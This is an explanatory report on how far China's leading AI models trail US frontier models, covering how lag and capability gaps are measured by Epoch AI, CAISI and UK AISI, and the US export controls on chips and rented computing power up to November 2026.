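# Whether China's AI industry can catch up with the leading US labs, and what cars and other industries suggest

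## What would it mean for China to catch up?

Large AI models are the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and newer programs that write code or carry out office tasks with little supervision. The best of them come from companies in the United States and China. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds them. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Observers disagree about what has happened since and what comes next, partly because they dispute the facts, but also in large part because they use "catching up" to mean quite different achievements.

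### The companies

| Company | What it is | Best-known models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US company that launched ChatGPT | GPT |
| Anthropic | US company that former OpenAI staff founded | Claude |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory | Gemini |
| Meta | US owner of Facebook and Instagram | Llama |
| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports now call SpaceXAI | Grok |
| DeepSeek | Chinese lab that began as a side project at a hedge fund | DeepSeek V and R series |
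| Alibaba | Chinese e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen |
| Moonshot AI | Beijing start-up | Kimi |
| Z.ai | Offshoot of Tsinghua University in Beijing, also called Zhipu or Knowledge Atlas | GLM |
| ByteDance | Chinese company behind TikTok | Doubao, Seedance |
| MiniMax | Chinese start-up | MiniMax |
| Xiaomi | Chinese maker of phones, appliances and cars | MiMo |

The Chinese list could be much longer. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies maintain their own model families. Even the food-delivery company Meituan has one, trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul argues that a single Chinese champion may never emerge, with different companies doing well in different areas, such as ByteDance in video, and that the country stays competitive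 when any one of them falls behind.

The point about resilience is fair, but it matters less to the question of which model is best, since a customer with a hard mathematics problem gains nothing from ByteDance's strength in video. China's many companies also held few of the top ranks in October 2026, when only three of the 15 models ranked on LiveBench, a general test, were Chinese, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Comparisons between the countries therefore usually set the best Chinese model at the time, whoever made it, against the best American one.

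### How a model is made

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, and the US company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The computing power these chips supply is called compute. Analysts measure training compute in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations performed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in March 2023, took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

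Developers first pretrain the model by having it predict each next fragment in a huge quantity of text and other data. After every batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to reduce the errors. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is still awkward to use. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and set it problems whose solutions a program can check, then reinforce whatever led to correct solutions. Much of a current model's skill at step-by-step reasoning, coding and operating other software comes from this stage.

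SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projected that it would take 55% by late 2026, with pretraining falling from 67% to 7%. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites these figures to explain why a large stock of raw data is worth less than it used to be. Pretraining runs did not necessarily shrink, because the two companies' total compute grew so much over the same period.

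After training, the company must run the model for its users, and every answer takes more compute. Some developers publish the model's parameters, or weights, so that others can run and modify it on their own hardware. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while most of the leading American ones are closed.

A shortage can affect one stage of model development well before another. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), which uses "SI" to mean AI, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes two pressures on Chinese labs. US defences against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, slow the intermediate releases that depend on post-training. Limits on renting chips abroad affect the big pretraining runs behind a new flagship, and those effects take longer to appear.

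### Five meanings of catching up

In the easiest sense, catching up means reaching the level that the best US models had a year earlier. Chinese developers have done this routinely. Epoch AI found that they lagged by seven months on average, though the longest lag was 14 months. Reaching this level matters because it is enough for many commercial uses, and a model that can help a hacker doesn't become harmless after a year.

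Matching the current best model is much harder, because better models keep coming out. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. It fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

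Matching the best model also means matching it across the full range of tasks. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* declared the US lead all but gone, citing a test of front-end coding (writing web pages and other things that users see). That result was real, but it doesn't show that the model as a whole had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) looked at the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published and found none on long documents or cyber operations and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, early results put Kimi K3 behind a US model that was seven months old.

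Taking the lead would mean that a Chinese model beats every American one overall and that US labs become the followers. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he points to electric vehicles, where Chinese firms became global leaders in a relatively short time. But catching up doesn't guarantee taking the lead, because a lab at the front can no longer follow directions that others have already shown to work. scaling01 lists following proven directions among the possible reasons for fast Chinese progress.

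Catching up commercially would mean winning users and revenue, which have so far gone to different countries. Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, while US companies earned far more direct revenue from theirs. Airbnb runs much of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen because it is fast and cheap. But Robert Lea, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst quoted in Mint, thinks a price war among more than 1,100 language models may keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030.

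The remaining sense of catching up is using AI across the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and vehicles. This is the stated aim of Beijing's "AI Plus" programme. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis partly to Chinese firms lacking the chips and money to compete on compute. American Affairs warns against reading it as settling for less. It suggests a compatible explanation, that the Chinese state has made a sincere and possibly sound judgement about where the benefits of AI will fall.

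Neither shows whether China can get around its chip shortage by using AI widely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to virtual employees, whose number depends on the compute available to run them, and estimates that the US had roughly ten times China's capacity in May 2025. If the comparison is right, a country could have an excellent model and still be unable to run enough copies of it. The shortage should matter less for small models in cars or phones than for systems that work for hours on a research problem.

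People often switch between these meanings in public debate. Qian complains that they mix frontier capability with its inputs, such as talent and electricity, and with later contests, such as sales, until China seems to be winning whatever the test results. From here on, "catching up" on its own means matching today's best model or taking the lead. This report covers users, revenue and industrial use where they affect either of those outcomes.

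### Lag and capability gap

The lag is the number of months between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same test on the same date. News reports call both "the gap". In October 2026, Mint reported that the US lead had shrunk to 3%, based on LiveBench scores of 83.4 and 81.1. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned of a lead of up to nine months, which was a forecast of the lag. Converting one measure into the other requires knowing how fast scores rise, and the top models' scores also bunch together on a test that ends at 100.

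With steady progress the conversion is simple:

capability gap = pace × lag

If a leader's score rises 12 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by 6 points. If both scores rise 24 points a year instead, the same six-month lag is a 12-point gap. The gap in scores doubles even though the follower is no further behind in time.

An observer is most likely to go wrong during the change of pace. Suppose the leader speeds up at month 0 and the follower does the same six months later:

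| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 94 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 3 | 106 | 97 | 9 points | 6 months |
| 6 | 112 | 100 | 12 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 124 | 112 | 12 points | 6 months |

For half a year the gap widens every month, so a chart of scores would wrongly suggest that the follower is falling further behind in time. Conversely, if the gap had stayed at 6 points after both had doubled their pace, the lag would have halved to three months, but the gap on the chart would look the same.

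Something like this did happen. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. After September 2024 it rose by 14 points a year. However, the gap in points does not exactly equal the gap in time multiplied by the pace. For early 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight models four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, but four months at 14 points a year is less than 5 points. The best scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so the gap in points is unusually large just after the leader releases a better model.

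The lag is also hard to measure because models improve in jumps. A new Chinese model usually scores between two American ones, so the lag is longer if an analyst dates it by the older, weaker one than by the newer, stronger one. An analyst can also fit a line through each country's releases and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it shows where the trend is heading. But a fitted line smooths out any sudden break in the trend, and when a model like Kimi K3 appears, people want to know whether there has been one.

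All these methods rely on release dates, but Anthropic's staff had a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. The lag between released models understates the gap between the labs unless Chinese developers hold back their models for as long.

The gap can also be measured backward or forward in time. Past releases can show how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Estimating when the follower will reach today's best requires a forecast, with assumptions about chips, people and methods. Zhipu's founder Tang Jie and Elon Musk disagreed about such a forecast in June 2026, when Tang told Musk that China would match Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's top model, before the end of the year (Shen, 2026, *China to match Anthropic’s top AI model in 2026*).

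In the invented example, the backward and forward lags are both six months while the follower keeps pace. If the follower slows to 12 points a year from month 12, its score that day still matches the leader's from six months earlier, but it will need a year to gain the 12 points that separate it from the leader's current score. The delays to Chinese flagship models that sources described in November 2026 also push back the date when China matches today's best models, before they show up in comparisons of released models.

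### From ChatGPT to late 2026

- **November 2022:** OpenAI launches ChatGPT, a month after Washington restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- **March 2023:** OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and US technology shares fall steeply.
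- **July to November 2025:** Moonshot releases Kimi K2 in July and K2 Thinking in November. OpenAI releases GPT-5 in August.
- **April 2026:** Anthropic launches Claude Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek previews V4.
- **June 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, and Z.ai releases GLM-5.2.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot announces Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July, a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Alibaba previews Qwen3.8-Max.
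- **August and September 2026:** Z.ai releases GLM-5.3. On 8 September three US agencies, including the FBI, accuse Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models. Beijing rejects the charge.
- **November 2026:** A US rule takes effect on 19 November that requires licences for supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power from data centres abroad. Z.ai releases GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing, smaller model, but its flagship GLM-5.5 is late. Moonshot's Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.
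- **December 2026:** US guidance of 1 December gives some operators that already supply such computing power until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue, VOA reports.

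## How far behind are the best Chinese models?

In July 2026, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, was one and a half months or about five months behind the best American models, depending on the index. Two government institutes tested its hacking skills and found it well behind the leaders. Most of this disagreement comes from what each test measures and which Chinese model the tester picked. Evaluators who run broad sets of tests on the same model reach surprisingly similar estimates.

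### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI gets the seven-month average since 2023 by measuring the gap for each day. It takes the ECI score of the best Chinese model that day and counts how long ago the leading American model last scored at that level or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

On this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. It grew this way in the second half of 2025. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored 145.3 in July, but by the end of the year no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which had scored 146.8 in April. Meanwhile, the best American score rose from about 147 to 154.

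Scores from that edition of the index also show how to turn points into months. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.60. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed ten days later with 152.03. If the best scores rise by 14 points a year, the difference converts as follows:

(152.03 − 144.60) ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.4 months

The release dates give a longer lag. The first American models to score above DeepSeek-V3.2's 144.60 were OpenAI's o4-mini and o3, both released on 16 April 2025, almost eight months before GPT-5.2. The formula underestimates the lag here because GPT-5.2 wasn't the leading model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.99 in November, and its lead of 9.39 points over DeepSeek-V3.2 converts to 8.0 months.

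Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results come in, so scores from different editions aren't comparable. The table below uses only Epoch AI's scores and release dates from the edition of 1 September 2026. It starts with DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 146.5, and includes every later model that set a new Chinese record. The lag is the time from the release of the first American model with a higher score to the release of the Chinese model. The capability gap is the difference in score between the Chinese model and the leading American model on the day the Chinese model came out.

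| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First US model above it | Lag | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months | 6.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 31 Mar 2026 | 149.4 | GPT-5 | 7.8 months | 9.2 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 Apr 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 months | 7.7 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 Apr 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
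| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 months | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

Chinese models gained ground unevenly in the first half of 2026. Qwen 3.6 Plus set a Chinese record but was still almost eight months behind. A week later, GLM-5.1 scored a point and a half higher, which took it past four more American models, including GPT-5, and cut the lag to less than five months. Kimi K3 then came closer than any earlier Chinese model on both measures.

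Measuring on release day also favours the Chinese models, because each lag is shortest then. By 1 September, no other Chinese model in the table had beaten Kimi K3, and its lag had grown to almost six months.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7, which would have put the model seven months behind on release, to 159.7, which would have put it less than three months behind. So the improvement from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K3 could be somewhat larger or smaller than it looks, and a change of a month or two between neighbouring rows means very little.

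### How CAISI turns test results into one score

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. CAISI (2026) scores them using item response theory, a method also used in school exams to mark pupils on a common scale when they sit different papers. It treats each model as a pupil and each benchmark task as an exam question.

The version that CAISI uses gives every model an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

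p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI starts with a grid showing which models solved which tasks. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the grid. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight so that a subject with thousands of questions can't dominate the others. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the subjects were cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

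CAISI then stretches the ability scale so that 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In spring 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds on any given task. What this does to the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

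- On an easy task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99.6% of the time.
- On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time.
- On a hard task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time.

Two models can therefore look identical on an easy test and far apart on a hard one, which is roughly what CAISI found:

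| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software repairs) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (unpublished software tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
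| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall scores with those of earlier American models and found it similar to GPT-5, or about eight months behind. Judged on mathematics alone, China would appear to have caught up.

Epoch AI's index, which uses a different collection of tests, shows almost the same lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. The two evaluators also roughly agree on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI's scores put GLM-5.2 just below both GPT-5.2 and the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro, a lag of nearly seven months.

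CAISI's eight-month figure is for DeepSeek, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by then, though people have often applied it to China as a whole. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were already ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro when it came out in April, and both were about five months behind the American frontier when they were released.

### Hacking and other long tasks

Chinese models trail US models by more on long tasks that require software tools than on exam questions. This was already true in late 2025, when CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking. The model beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

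The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the lag in this area more closely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that on 70 narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed frontier models four to seven months older. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, but the open-weight models it reported on here were Chinese.

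GLM-5.2's closest match on these narrow tests was Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI's own cyber tests gave the same match. But UK AISI also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in which a model has to chain 32 steps together. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of a seven-month-old American model that hadn't been at the frontier in cyber work.

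Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target in 41 tries, while the strongest models did so in 20 of 41 on average.

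The institutes didn't convert these results into a lag in months, and their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark. They also switched off the American companies' extra safety filters, so they compared Kimi K3 with the strongest version of each US model rather than the public one. That's the right choice for comparing capability, but it makes the gap look wider than an ordinary customer would find it.

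### Why leaderboards and tests disagree

Chinese models do best on leaderboards where people vote. On Arena, users compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* adds that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard.

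GLM-5.2 had come close a month earlier. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives it 1,593 points on Arena's web development ranking against 1,654 for Claude Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 61-point gap means that voters would prefer GLM-5.2 in about 41% of direct comparisons. That's a respectable result, but the ranking measures what people like. They can judge the look of a web page in seconds, whereas checking whether a large program handles rare errors could take days. Voters also choose the tasks, and if both models can do most of them, the ranking will show little of the stronger model's advantage.

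Public benchmarks have objective answers but a different weakness. Their questions are on the internet and can end up in a model's training data. Even without such leakage, a developer can train a model on similar problems until its score rises faster than the general ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Clark, who is not a neutral judge because he co-founded a competitor, suspects this of Kimi K3, whose scores he finds exceptionally strong but whose behaviour he finds somewhat brittle. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a friendlier explanation for the scores of Z.ai's next model: the company is very good at what it does and has worked on this line of models for longer than almost anyone.

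The choice of benchmarks can matter more than any of this. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. In CAISI's tests, it was level with a model that was eight months old. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but when CAISI tested the models on PortBench, which Z.ai couldn't have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reports that Z.ai claimed in August that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a cyber benchmark. Given the gap between Z.ai's earlier claim and CAISI's result, the new claim is weak evidence until it is tested independently.

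Indexes that average many benchmarks have the same problem, because someone has to choose what goes into the average. Within days of Kimi K3's announcement, scaling01 measured it as 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Epoch AI's later score for the model leaves the ECI range unchanged. Agent tasks and short coding problems, areas where Chinese developers have concentrated, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. The ECI instead estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. That makes it the better guide to general capability, though the Artificial Analysis index may well be more useful to a company that wants a coding assistant.

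### Is CAISI's comparison fair?

Supporters of open-weight models objected to CAISI's findings. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News in which critics called the DeepSeek evaluation a "hit piece". They argued that unpublished tests such as PortBench are tilted against open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. CAISI replied that it had committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results.

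The objection as stated is weak, because American developers shouldn't be able to prepare for an unpublished test either. Such a test is the best way to find out whether a model's skill extends to new problems. If Chinese models' scores drop further than American models' scores when the questions are new, that would be evidence that their skill extends less well.

A better version of the complaint is that some companies might have seen the questions. CAISI runs open-weight Chinese models on its own servers, but it reaches closed American models through cloud services, so it has to send the test questions to outside servers. The ARC-AGI-2 set is likewise only "semi-private" because some outside parties may have had access to it. There's no evidence that any company trained on these questions, but outsiders can't inspect PortBench or repeat the test, so they have to trust that none did.

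CAISI isn't disinterested either. NIST, the standards institute it belongs to, says that CAISI's work on Chinese models responds to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and that CAISI is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. In *China is falling behind in the AI race* (May 2026), The Decoder suspected a political agenda, noting that CAISI's chart showed the US pulling away while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant gap.

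But several facts support CAISI's estimates. It reproduced the developers' own results on a public science test to check that it was running their models properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a mathematics prompt supplied by Z.ai. Without it, the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on the abstract puzzles, which CAISI didn't write. Most importantly, Epoch AI's index put the same two models in nearly the same places. CAISI's dating of individual models therefore looks sound, but choosing DeepSeek to represent China made the country's position in spring 2026 look worse than it was.

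### From July to November 2026

News about the second half of 2026 conflicts. In October, Mint reported a 3% American lead on LiveBench, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7% in March. These percentages depend on the test and can't be converted into months, but the fall on LiveBench is evidence that Chinese models have improved on that test.

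The Artificial Analysis index suggests the opposite. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 and the leading model 60. By 27 November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Artificial Analysis changed its method between those dates, so the rise from 3 points to 18 doesn't mean the capability gap grew sixfold. The change is probably why the newer Kimi model scored ten points less than its predecessor. Chinese models also did slightly worse on the tests Artificial Analysis added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. Still, 18 points is a large gap on the November version, and Tom's Hardware placed OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two models.

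There's less evidence about the lag in months for this period. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that put the difference between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months, and it expected the lag to have widened since Anthropic released Fable 5.2. That is a second-hand figure for one pair of models, but it fits the September table, where Kimi K3 was already almost six months behind and the lag was still growing.

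The real lag is longer than the gap between release dates when US labs hold back finished models. If OpenAI held GPT-5.4 Pro for six weeks before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 as soon as it was ready, then Moonshot was nearly six months behind OpenAI instead of 4.4. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at US labs could add about a month to the lag.

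The capability gap is even wider when a stronger unreleased model is counted. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched through a programme called Project Glasswing. On the test of turning software flaws into attacks, it scored 57%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 21% for GLM-5.2. Counting Mythos Preview raises the American lead over GLM-5.2 on this test from about 20 percentage points to 36. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but they have less reason to hold them back while trying to catch up. The published lags are therefore more likely to be too short than too long.

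The measurements show that the lag shortened but was growing again at the last available reading. On Epoch AI's index, it fell from seven and a half months at the end of 2025 to between four and five in July 2026, and UK AISI's cyber tests showed a similar improvement. By late November it had probably returned to six months or more, though the evidence for this is thinner. Qian is right that evaluations have kept showing China months behind even while the public kept expecting it to catch up. Since 2023, the lag has fluctuated around six months or slightly more without closing.

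## How much computing power can Chinese developers get?

Estimates from 2025 put China's computing power for AI at between a tenth and a fifth of the US total. Until late 2026, Chinese developers could make up part of the difference by renting American chips in other countries. The US rule of 19 November 2026 threatens that supply and will hurt some Chinese labs far more than others.

### Estimates for the two countries

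In spring 2025, RAND estimated that the US had ten times as much compute as China. Epoch AI catalogued individual AI supercomputers around the world that spring and found a ratio of five to one, with about 75% of their combined performance in the US and 15% in China. But the catalogue covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose what they own. Both countries have added a lot of computing power since, so these ratios are only a rough guide to late 2026.

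National totals also understate the problem for a Chinese lab that wants to build the best model, because so many companies share China's smaller total. If three US labs divided the American total equally and ten Chinese labs equally divided a total one-tenth the size, each American lab would have about 33 times as much compute as each Chinese one. The largest Chinese companies actually have much more than an equal share, though the small start-ups behind Kimi and GLM do not have that advantage.

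Chinese developers get compute in three main ways. They buy chips for data centres in China, either Chinese chips such as Huawei's or whichever Nvidia models US rules allow at the time. They also rent chips in data centres abroad, and some use chips smuggled into the country.

A count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be numerous. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 discussion of new US rules, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud businesses. He also estimated that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Not all of that capacity is for AI chips, and Patel didn't give a figure for the Chinese share.

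Smuggling is even harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 140,000 chips would be a substantial supply, but smuggled chips tend to arrive in small batches and without the manufacturer's support, which makes them less useful for a large training run than the same number of rented chips in one building.

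### Controls on chips, 2022 to 2026

The US rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main Nvidia chips in the dispute compare as follows:

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
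| H100 | 16,000 | Licence required since 2022 |
| A800 | 5,000 | Special version, on sale until October 2023 |
| H800 | 16,000 | Special version, on sale until October 2023 |
| H20 | Just under 2,400 | Special version, licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 16,000 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The first controls, imposed in October 2022, applied to chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links. Slow links hinder training, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, but good engineers can work around much of the problem. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s.

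In October 2023 the US closed this route. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules dropped link speed as a criterion and adopted performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. The rules also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers using middlemen. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slow its links were. According to Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, a lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6.

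Nvidia's next special version, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, which makes it a poor chip for pretraining. But it works well for serving users because its memory is very fast, and a model spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory when it writes an answer. The Trump administration imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, then agreed that summer to let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

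President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that the US would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, put this into effect on 13 January with *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The bureau would consider each application if the seller met certain conditions. One condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to US customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to avoid giving access to people the rules exclude.

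Permission did little for supply at first. By July 2026, few H200s had reached China.

### Why renting remained legal

A Chinese company could rent the chips it couldn't buy. In 2009 the bureau advised that selling computing power over a network wasn't an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received only the results of the computation, not the chips or any controlled software.

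The Biden administration tried to limit the supply of chips worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Instead, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned suppliers about cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The bureau called such work a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning made some deals riskier but didn't ban ordinary commercial rental.

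Since November 2023, a Chinese company has needed a licence to receive advanced chips at its own data centres in any country. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) reports that the bureau restated this on 31 May 2026. But the bureau also said that data centres that might already have received chips without a licence didn't have to stop using them for now.

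### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to rented chips. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere. An operator that already has the chips needs a licence to begin serving such customers on that scale.

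Using an intermediary doesn't avoid the requirement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers customers that train or provide models for Chinese companies. If a data centre refuses to tell its supplier whom it serves, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

The threshold is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 750 H100s, or fewer of any more powerful chip. Chips in separate buildings count together if a network lets them share work as a single unit. With cooling and other equipment, 750 H100s draw about one megawatt, a tiny fraction of the three gigawatts Patel described in Malaysia.

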